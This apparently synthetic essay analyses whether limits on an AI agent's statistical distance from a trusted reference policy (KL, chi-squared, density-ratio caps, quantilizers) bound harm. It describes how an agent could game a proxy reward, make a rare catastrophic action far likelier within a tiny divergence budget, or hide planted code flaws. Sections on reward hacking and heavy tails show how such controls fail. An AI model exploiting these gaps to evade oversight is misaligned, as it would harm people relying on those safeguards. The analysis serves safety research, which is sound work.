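# Small changes in action, large changes in outcome: do limits on distributional distance bound harm?

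## The argument and the limits it tries to escape

A distance-based bound is a guarantee that an artificial agent can do only limited harm, because its behavior stays statistically close to behavior that people already accept as safe enough. Developers of language models have long relied on an informal version of it. They train a model to earn a high score and subtract a penalty as the model drifts from the one they started with. The objection is that a capable agent might act almost exactly as a trusted one would and still cause a very different outcome, since one changed character can break a program and one order can move a market.

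### Proxies and ordinary behavior

Suppose a basketball club leaves recruitment to an automated scout. The scout's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, here the probability of signing each candidate. The club wants to win games, so winning is the true reward. Nobody can measure future wins at a tryout, so the club scores the scout on the height of the players it signs, which is the proxy reward. The club's human scouts have done a tolerable job for years, and their habits (or a statistical model of them) can serve as the reference policy, the baseline for measuring how far the automated scout has strayed.

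Among the basketball players whom human scouts sign, the taller ones tend to be better, so height looks like a sound proxy for ability. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a forum post that classifies the ways proxies fail, gives an extreme case. A scout that simply maximizes height would sign Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), whose height came from a pituitary disorder and who needed leg braces to walk. This failure is called extremal Goodhart. A proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary situations stops tracking it in unusual ones, and hard optimization tends to lead to unusual ones. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress that there may be little warning, because the proxy can look fine throughout weak optimization and fail only when stronger optimization enters a domain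 where the correlation never held.

They also observe that "typical" outputs avoid the problem. The hopeful reply is that if the designers checked the proxy on ordinary behavior, the check still applies to an agent that stays close to that behavior. The scout may favor tall players, but it will hardly ever sign someone as tall as Robert Wadlow, because the human scouts hardly ever would.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this reply into a theorem. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Then for any policy that never goes where the reference never goes,

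gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of its standard deviations. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence (defined below) between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations and actions they visit over time. With r = 0.9 and a divergence of 0.25, a policy with the same proxy score as the reference policy can lose at most about a quarter of a standard deviation of true reward. This limits harm, but Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on the distribution of actions alone can guarantee such a limit. Language-model developers have generally used penalties on actions.

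### Measuring the distance

Write P for the agent's distribution over actions and Q for the reference's. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define the three distances that matter most here:

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. This equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event.
- KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
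- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x).

Only total variation is strictly a metric. The other two change when P and Q are swapped, and KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent ever does something the reference never does. A cruder alternative is a density-ratio cap, which limits how many times more likely any action can be under the agent than under the reference. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of the reference's actions, satisfy such a cap by construction.

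Suppose an agent can take either a normal route or a shortcut. In both columns below, it takes the shortcut ten percentage points more often than the reference does.

| | Common shortcut | Rare shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reference takes it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Agent takes it | 20% | 10.1% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | 0.044 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.11 | 10 |
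| Largest density ratio | 2 | 101 |

Total variation does not depend on whether the shortcut was rare to begin with. KL divergence, however, grows about eightfold from the left column to the right, and chi-squared divergence grows about ninetyfold. The limit's choice of distance therefore matters to a designer who fears rare actions.

*Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026), a mathematics paper, collects some standard facts that tie these numbers to harm. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation. Total variation between two distributions cannot increase when the same computation is applied to both. Outcomes follow from what the agent does and how the world responds. So if the full record of an episode differs from the reference's by a total variation of 0.01, no outcome becomes more than one percentage point more likely,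 however sensitive the environment is to small changes. If harm can range from zero to H, expected harm rises by at most 0.01 × H.

This guarantee is the strongest argument that limits on distributional distance bound harm, and the objection has to work around it. It leaves two gaps. First, a one-percentage-point increase in probability is large if the outcome is a catastrophe. Second, the guarantee depends on similarity over the whole episode, which is rarely what people mean when they call two agents similar.

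KL divergence became the usual measure of distance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model against a second model that predicts human preferences. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the usual objective as maximizing E[U(π)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where U is the proxy reward, π the agent's policy, π₀ the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the same quantity to measure the amount of optimization. By this measure, drawing 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the best score gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They warned against using KL to compare different training methods, and noted in passing that tiny, well-targeted changes might alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

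Developers have since moved away from the penalty. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, most 2026 recipes for tool-using agents omit it. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi's developers keep no reference policy. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. Developers now limit drift from the version of the model that generated the training samples, which keeps training stable but has little to do with a trusted baseline. Even without a penalty, training on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the starting point, but for many current agents no one enforces that closeness.

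### The objection in premises

1. Some environments have high leverage: a few actions can decide a large outcome.
2. The decisive actions look like ordinary ones.
3. A capable agent can find the points of leverage and pick the action that serves its objective.
4. Therefore an agent can stay close to the reference policy and still cause drastically different outcomes, and closeness does not bound harm.

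The claim about leverage is the easiest to accept. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes the opposite condition. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Many settings don't meet this condition. Christiano adds that meeting it would not make the world safe, since things could still deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which humans understand.

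Experiments on language models provide evidence for the claim that decisive actions look ordinary. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied individual answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven tasks. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they substituted alternatives that were probable under the model and had it complete the text many times. They found many tokens at which the final answer changed, including a punctuation mark and the choice between "that" and "who". On one trivia question, the likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token, and then changed to a different actress.

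These forks add little to the agent's distance from the reference policy because the reference often takes them itself. If the reference picks a token 30% of the time and the agent always picks it, that choice adds log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. Likewise, if an outcome has probability q under the reference policy, an agent that makes it certain must move at least log(1/q) nats from the reference in total. Guaranteeing an outcome that almost never follows from trusted behavior therefore requires a large total distance, no matter which innocent-looking token leads to it.

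Whether an agent can find the points of leverage is a separate question. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Depending on the training method, the model's probabilities barely changed at more than 83% or more than 98% of token positions. The team then had the original model write answers to competition problems, taking a token from the trained model only where the two clearly disagreed. With one of the training methods, about 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers erased the gain. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader.

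Training found a sparse set of decisive choices without anyone pointing them out, but the problems had checkable answers and allowed endless practice. An agent that wanted to crash a market would get far fewer tries.

### Three things "small" can mean

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, because the meaning of "close" changes along the way. A change can be small in appearance, meaning that few characters or words differ; in per-step distance, the divergence averaged over single actions or tokens; or in total distance, the divergence summed over the whole episode. The premise about ordinary-looking actions concerns appearance, but the guarantee that outcomes keep nearly the same probabilities requires a small total distance.

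An edit that looks tiny can have a large KL divergence. For example, a program might need a loop that runs while i < n. A model of good programmers, given the preceding code, might write "<" almost always and "<=" once in 10,000 times. An agent that always writes "<=" has added one character, which a tired reviewer may well miss. But its KL divergence from the model is log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, nearly as much as picking the best of 60,000 answers with Gao and colleagues' method, so a strict KL limit would have blocked the edit.

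Real bugs often do stand out in this way. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports, from ten Java projects, that buggy code tends to be less probable under a statistical language model than the code that fixes it. But some bugs are as probable as their fixes. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues gave Codex, an early coding model, the code that came just before 16,899 known one-statement bugs. Codex and similar models reproduced the bug up to twice as often as the fix, and Codex gave the two about equal probability. The distance a small edit adds depends on how likely the reference was to write it, so a limit on distance gives no protection against a mistake the reference itself makes.

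Small distances at each step can add up to a large total distance over a long episode. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* quoted the example of a car whose safe policy drives slowly along a cliff, where even a slight rise in the probability of a sharp right turn can end in disaster. Suppose the drive involves 10,000 steering decisions, and the safe policy swerves once in a million decisions while the agent swerves once in 10,000. The divergence at each decision is about 0.0004 nats, too small for an observer to notice. Yet the agent has a 63% chance of going over the edge, against 1% for the safe policy, and the total distance is about 2.3 nats. The total is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, because a given turn has the same effect whichever policy makes it.

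Published figures don't always make clear whether a distance is an average or a total. The definition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is an average over the situations that a policy reaches, while the sample code in Lambert's lecture adds up the distance over the whole answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gave each of the 38 substituted tokens in *Sparse but Critical* a one-in-five chance and the trained model always picks it. Over an answer of about a thousand tokens, that comes to 0.06 nats per token and 61 nats in total. The total is large even though the average is tiny and the text looks almost the same.

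### Four questions for each case

Any example of a small action with a large outcome counts for or against the objection only once these questions have answers.

1. In what sense was the change small: in appearance, per step or in total?
2. What would it have cost in distance? This requires naming a reference policy and estimating how often it would have done the same thing.
3. Could an agent have aimed at the outcome? Sensitivity alone makes accidents likelier. Steering also takes the ability to predict which small action leads where.
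4. Would a limit on consequences have done better? An impact measure penalizes or limits how much an agent changes the world, whatever its actions look like, but someone has to specify which changes count.

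## A one-in-a-million action: what each distance permits

Suppose an agent can take an action that causes a loss of $1 billion, and the reference policy takes that action in one episode out of a million. The reference policy's expected loss from the action is $1,000 per episode, which its owners might accept. Suppose also that the agent's designers never noticed the danger and that the proxy reward happens to favor the action. How likely can the agent make the action while staying within a limit on its distance from the reference policy?

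As with the one-character edit in the previous section, only the action's probability under the reference policy matters, not its appearance. The distances below are total distances unless the text mentions single decisions.

### Outcomes cannot differ more than actions do

The previous section's guarantee about total variation is one case of the data-processing inequality, which also covers the other distances. By this inequality, two policies' outcome distributions in the same environment are no further apart than their distributions over whole sequences of actions. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove it for KL divergence and for the logarithm of the largest density ratio in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) notes that it also holds for the f-divergences, which include total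 variation and chi-squared divergence.

For a density-ratio cap the proof takes one line. Let w(a) be the probability that the action sequence a ends in disaster. If the agent is never more than 100 times likelier than the reference to produce any sequence, then

Σ P(a) w(a) ≤ 100 × Σ Q(a) w(a)

The left side is the agent's probability of disaster, and the sum on the right is the reference's. In an environment where tiny differences between actions decide the outcome, w varies sharply from one sequence to the next. But the same w appears on both sides, so this variation doesn't affect the bound.

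For KL divergence, it helps to split the distance in two:

KL(whole episode) = KL(disaster or no disaster) + average KL(everything else, once that answer is known)

Neither part can be negative, so the distance on the yes-or-no question never exceeds the total. The split also shows that an agent can make a disaster more likely with the smallest total distance by changing nothing else. Such an agent behaves exactly like the reference whenever it doesn't cause the disaster, so an inspector who watched only those episodes couldn't distinguish it from the reference.

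The inequality requires the environment to respond the same way to the same actions, whoever takes them. If traders react differently to an order when they know a machine sent it, w is no longer the same on both sides. The action sequence must also include everything the agent does that affects the world, such as when it sends messages as well as what they say.

### The price of a 1% chance

For a yes-or-no event, the KL divergence has a simple formula, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives. If the event has probability p under the agent and r under the reference, the distance is

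p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.000001, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, for a total of about 0.08 nats. That distance is enough to raise the expected loss from $1,000 to $10 million. An agent would move about as far from the reference by always writing a word that the reference writes 92% of the time.

A 1% chance of the disaster requires little KL divergence because KL divergence is an average over the agent's own behavior. The agent is 10,000 times likelier than the reference to take the action, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, but this counts only in the 1% of episodes in which the agent takes the action. The divergence rises quickly at higher probabilities, to 6.2 nats for a 50% chance of the disaster and 13.8 nats for certainty.

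An agent at a tiny total distance can't make a rare disaster likely, but it can make the disaster 10,000 times likelier, raising its chance from one in a million to 1%. The strongest form of the objection is therefore wrong, though a weaker form holds. Whether a 1% chance is acceptable depends on how often the agent can take it. If designers restart the measurement each day and allow 0.08 nats every time, the agent could cause the disaster about once every hundred days on average.

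### Other limits on the same action

The table gives the highest probability that each limit permits for this action and for a rarer one, which has the same loss but a reference probability of one in a billion.

| Limit | Action at 1 in a million | Expected loss | Action at 1 in a billion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | 0.0001% | $1,000 | 0.0000001% | $1 |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
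| KL divergence of 0.08 nats | about 1% | about $10 million | 0.55% | $5.5 million |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.08 | 0.028% | $280,000 | 0.0009% | $9,000 |
| Density-ratio cap of 100 | 0.01% | $100,000 | 0.00001% | $100 |

The sizes of these limits are somewhat arbitrary, since a designer could set the density-ratio cap at 10,000 and permit the same 1% as the KL limit does. Comparing the two actions is more informative. When the action becomes a thousand times rarer, a total variation limit permits exactly as much of it as before, and a KL limit permits a little over half as much. A chi-squared limit reduces the permitted probability about 32-fold, the square root of a thousand, and a density-ratio cap reduces it a thousandfold. A designer who is reassured that the reference would almost never take such an action is relying on its rarity, and KL divergence gives that rarity very little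 weight.

Chi-squared limits are also at least as strict as KL limits of the same size. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ², so an agent within a chi-squared divergence of 0.08 is also within a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small chi-squared divergence. The agent with the 1% chance has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

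The contrast is sharper when developers subtract a penalty from the reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead of enforcing a hard limit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the best policies under two kinds of penalty, where rewards run from 0 to R and the penalty has strength β. A KL penalty lets the agent make an action up to about exp(R/β) times more likely than it is under the reference. Adding chi-squared divergence to the penalty lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. If the billion-dollar action earns the full reward R and everything else earns nothing, the KL-penalized agent takes it about 2% of the time when R/β is 10. Halving the penalty strength, which raises R/β to 20, increases this to 99.8%. Under the combined penalty, the agent takes the action about 9 times in a million at the first setting and 18 at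 the second.

A designer who tunes a KL penalty by trial and error could therefore go from a slight risk to near certainty in one adjustment. Huang and colleagues have another reason to prefer chi-squared divergence, which is that it measures how far the accuracy of a reward model trained on the reference policy's behavior carries over to another policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem about correlated proxies uses it for the same reason.

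### Quantilizers: a distance limit stated as a cost

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an agent whose closeness to the reference comes with a guarantee about harm. A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the reference's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the reference takes them. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference, and as q shrinks toward zero it comes closer to maximizing the proxy over everything the reference might do.

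The guarantee follows from one property. Each action that makes the cut becomes at most 1/q times likelier than before, and every other action drops to zero, so P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q for every action a. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ Q(a) c(a)

and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. As MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, puts it in numbers, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as its reference and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. For the billion-dollar action, the 0.01-quantilizer's expected loss is at most $100,000.

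The quantilizer's guarantee covers every cost c, including those nobody has imagined, so nobody has to know what c is. A limit on consequences could forbid the billion-dollar loss outright, but only if someone had thought to list it.

Taylor also proved that no strategy does better under the same constraint. Suppose a designer requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the reference's for every cost function. If the agent made any action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, a cost function that put all its cost on that action would violate this limit. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a density-ratio cap of 1/q. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) states the equivalence more generally: the largest density ratio equals the largest ratio of expected values over all non-negative functions.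 A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under this cap by raising the best action to its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

The 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its reference, since choosing only from a set with reference probability q gives a divergence of log(1/q). This is more than fifty times the divergence of the agent with the 1% chance of disaster, yet the quantilizer is a hundred times less likely to cause disaster. Its divergence comes from favoring good actions everywhere, while the other agent's comes entirely from making a single rare action more likely.

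Best-of-N sampling, the widely used method that Gao and colleagues measured, is closely related to quantilization. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the best score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method is open to reward hacking (high scores for answers that aren't good) when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. But best-of-N can only return an answer that came up among the N draws, so it makes no answer more than N times likelier. Even with 60,000 draws, the chance of the one-in-a-million action is at most 5.8%. The KL divergence from the reference is then about 10 nats, and a KL limit of that size would by itself permit a chance of about 76%. Knowing how an agent came to differ from its reference can therefore give a much tighter bound than knowing only the KL divergence.

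Quantilizers have had few practical tests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built three small tasks with flawed proxies and used recordings of people playing them as the reference. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, and the proxy was how far right it was. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was video pinball, where a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey's true reward penalized. Agents that maximized the proxy gamed all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than those agents. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

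The theorem applied to only one of the three tasks, pinball, and the good result was not in pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned from recorded games, and they only approximated the true distribution. Pinball had 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four games, which is very little to learn from. The hopping task had ten times as many recordings.

### When the reference carries the risk

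Each of these guarantees caps risk at a multiple of the reference's own risk. If the reference caused the billion-dollar loss once in a thousand episodes instead of once in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause it in one episode out of ten.

In practice designers rarely know which of these references they have. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), a method for adapting a safe policy to a new task, starts by running the safe policy many times and counting failures. By its formula, if N runs pass without a failure, the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Establishing a risk of at most one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million clean runs. After 10,000 clean runs, designers could rule out only risks above about 3 in 10,000. A density-ratio cap of 100 would then allow a 3% chance of disaster and an expected loss of $30 million. Designers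 with only 10,000 runs therefore need another basis for the one-in-a-million figure, such as an understanding of why the reference avoids the action.

One way around this is to rely on several references instead of one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a procedure that combines k models, at least s of which are safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that answer under each of the k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer.

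The chance that a round produces a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the risk of any kind of harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 100 and safe models that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, the combined risk is at most 0.01%, the same as for the 0.01-quantilizer. One malicious model can't raise this limit, however high a probability it assigns to its own answers.

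An output can look ordinary and still have a very large density ratio. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that some flaws planted in code, and some messages hidden in images, are impossible to detect by inspecting the output. Comparing the models' probabilities for the output can reveal them, because the model that planted the flaw was far more likely to write that exact code than the other models were.

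The method has considerable limitations. Its guarantee is weak unless the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. Even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and when they do, the procedure usually returns no answer. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over many prompts.

### Many decisions in a row

Suppose the agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and the reference makes each one by tossing a fair coin. Only one pattern of answers triggers the billion-dollar loss. There are 1,048,576 patterns, so the reference's risk is about one in a million. If the agent acts as a 0.5-quantilizer on each choice separately, it can always pick the answer it prefers, because the reference gives each answer half the time. If the pattern that triggers the loss scores highest on the proxy, the agent produces it every time.

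No single choice became more than twice as likely as before, and any one of them would look normal to an observer. Over the whole episode, though, the density ratio is about a million and the total distance is 13.9 nats. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor's paper already showed ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games.

The obvious repair is to quantilize whole plans instead of single decisions. This restores the guarantee but leaves little room for improvement in a long episode. If every decision has the same cap, keeping the overall density ratio under 100 across 1,000 decisions means the agent can make each action at most about 0.46% more likely than the reference does. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by assuming that their costs are independent. It gives an efficient algorithm, but the assumption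 excludes the coin-toss example, where each choice is harmless by itself and only the combination causes harm.

Cloete and colleagues tested how much this matters for an agent that isn't trying to cause harm. Their reference policy steered a simulated robot around a hazard to a goal, and they bounded its risk of failure at 0.009. They then adapted the policy to go faster, under a cap α on the density ratio at each step. The guaranteed bound is 0.009 × α^T, where T is the largest number of steps in an episode. To keep T down to 21, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as normal. Even so, at a cap of about 1.25, the bound reached 1 and became useless.

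The robot did far better than that. From 1,000 test runs at each setting, Cloete and colleagues put its risk of failure at no more than about 0.025 for every cap up to 1.25. That range of caps includes the unchanged reference policy, so the rise from 0.009 probably reflects the smaller number of runs. The figure was still about 0.025 at a cap of 100 when they trained the faster policy with the cap in place. They also applied the cap to a policy that had already learned to drive straight at the goal. Its failures rose steeply as the cap loosened, and at 100 its average path crossed the hazard.

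The bound of α^T describes an agent that uses its freedom at every step to move toward the disaster. It is far too pessimistic for most agents, which don't do this, but it may be about right for an agent whose proxy reward leads it toward the disaster.

### Hidden gains as well as hidden losses

Taylor's theorem assumes that costs are never negative, so the proxy can omit harms but not benefits. Carey drops this assumption and defines the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference.

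If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. For the billion-dollar action, k is $1,000, so a 0.01-quantilizer loses $100,000 in the worst case, while imitation loses $1,000. Quantilizing is guaranteed to beat imitation if picking from the top 1% raises the proxy reward by more than $99,000.

The quantilizer's guarantee weakens quickly if hidden gains are possible. If those gains can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, or 99c for a 0.01-quantilizer. The reference's record might look acceptable only because large hidden gains offset large hidden losses, and the quantilizer may keep the losses but lose the gains. Carey shows that if losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization of the proxy, never from anything in between.

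If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the reference policy guarantees a lower bound on expected reward. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. Suppose the first action carries a large hidden loss and the second a large hidden gain, sized so that they cancel under the reference. The reference's average reward is then unchanged, but the other policy's expected reward falls, and it can be made arbitrarily low by increasing the loss and gain together.

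The argument also holds without rare actions. Suppose the reference chooses with equal probability between two routine actions, one that gains $1 billion and one that loses $1 billion, so it breaks even on average. An agent that takes the losing action 51% of the time has an expected loss of $20 million. Its total variation from the reference is 0.01, its KL divergence is 0.0002 nats, its chi-squared divergence is 0.0004 and its largest density ratio is 1.02. Every limit in the table above would allow this agent. This is consistent with the total variation guarantee, which allows an expected loss of up to 1% of the $2 billion range, or $20 million. The guarantee is weak when the reference risks such large sums in every episode.

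Taylor recognized this problem. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could be true of many everyday actions if small causes have large effects, as in the butterfly effect. But if nobody, including the agent, can tell which of two actions will turn out badly, both have about the same expected value, and taking one slightly more often changes little on average, even if the effects are large. The $20 million loss arises only if the agent's departures from the reference are correlated with the bad outcomes. Carey's theorem assumes the worst possible correlation. An agent could produce something similar if it could foresee the effects of its small choices and its proxy reward favored the harmful ones.

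## Rare actions with extreme payoffs

The billion-dollar action in the previous section involved a fixed sum, so limiting its probability also limited the expected loss. Other environments have a range of possible outcomes, each rarer and more extreme than the last. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the probability of extreme proxy rewards falls slowly enough as the rewards grow, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. This matters for the objection because the result holds for total distance, not only for distance per step.

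### Heavy and light tails

Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some cities have thousands of times the population of an average town. Height has a light tail and city size a heavy one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every a > 0,

e^(ax) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution that fails this test is light-tailed. A power-law (or Pareto) quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1 has an average of 2, and so does an exponential quantity that exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2). Doubling x always makes the power-law quantity four times less likely to exceed it. The exponential quantity is about 150 times less likely to exceed 20 than 10, and more than a billion trillion times less likely to exceed 200 than 100.

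### A large gain at almost no distance

The proof starts from the distribution of proxy reward under the reference policy and changes it in one way:

1. Pick a threshold t and a constant c.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all values above t, by the same factor, until they total c/t. Scale down the rest to make room.
3. The agent now gets more than t in a fraction c/t of episodes, so for large t its mean reward rises by at least about c.
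4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Pr(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm in step 4 grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The gain remains at least c, and c can be any number.

With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the power-law quantity exceeds a million once in a trillion episodes under the reference and once in 100,000 under the agent. Values above a million average two million, so they add 20 to the mean, raising it from 2 to about 22. The KL divergence is 0.00015 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for the exponential quantity.

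| Threshold t | Agent's chance of exceeding t | Power law: mean | Power law: KL | Exponential: mean | Exponential: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 22 | 0.08 nats | 12 | 4.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 22 | 0.00015 nats | 12 | 5.0 nats |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001% | 22 | 0.0000002 nats | 12 | 5.0 nats |

Under the exponential, raising the threshold doesn't help the agent, because the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the falling probability. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference distribution is light-tailed, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the mean. With a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, no policy could raise the exponential's mean by as much as 2%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for rewards with tails as thin as a bell curve's, the gain is at most proportional to the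 square root of the KL divergence, whatever the training algorithm.

The theorem also applies to language models because a model's answer is a sequence of tokens and its score depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends on its score, then derives the token probabilities that produce this distribution. The KL divergence summed over the whole answer is as small as in the table, and at any single token it is no larger.

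### From no gain to harm

In the theorem, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The true reward is light-tailed, but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward stays close to the reference policy's. Subtracting a KL penalty doesn't rule them out, because however strong the penalty is, some policy has an arbitrarily high penalized score.

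Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic" because the designers have gained nothing from their optimization. But nobody is worse off than under the reference policy, which people had already accepted. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The theorem establishes only the weak law, so it does not support the objection, which requires the strong one.

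An extension of the theorem shows that a small distance can also allow large harm if losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose the loss per episode under the reference policy, in thousands of dollars, follows the power law above, so that the average loss is $2,000. The reference loses more than $1 billion once in a trillion episodes. An agent that does so once in 100,000 episodes loses about $22,000 on average, at a distance of 0.00015 nats from the reference. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of $1 trillion, the average loss is about $2 million and the distance only about 0.00003 nats. An inspector who watched 10,000 episodes of the first agent would have a 90% chance of seeing none of its billion-dollar losses.

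This shows only that policies with extreme losses exist at tiny distances. If gains are heavy-tailed too, so do policies with huge hidden gains. An agent moves toward the losses only if its proxy reward is high where they are extreme, as it might be if the agent works for a trading firm that counts revenue and ignores liability.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of this kind of link. The true goal averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and the proxy's heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting outcomes with ever higher proxy scores drives the goal toward zero. But this selection also takes an agent far from its reference, as a very small q does for a quantilizer. The example therefore supports the claim that a proxy can lead toward harm, but not that the agent stays close to its reference while this happens.

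A tight chi-squared limit would block the power-law agent, whose chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row of the table. But with a shallower tail, such as 1/x^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would also shrink to zero as the threshold grew. A density-ratio cap still works as long as the reference's average loss is finite. Limiting consequences would work too: if someone could cap the loss at $1 million per episode, an agent within 0.00015 nats of the reference could raise the average loss by less than $100.

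### Do reward models have heavy tails?

The theorem's relevance to language models depends on how reward models' scores are distributed. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped, while Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences, which are closer to what a trained model would produce. Starling's scores for these looked light-tailed.

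Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored about 2.2 points, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^−1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. If the scores were heavy-tailed, a policy could raise its average score far more at the same distance.

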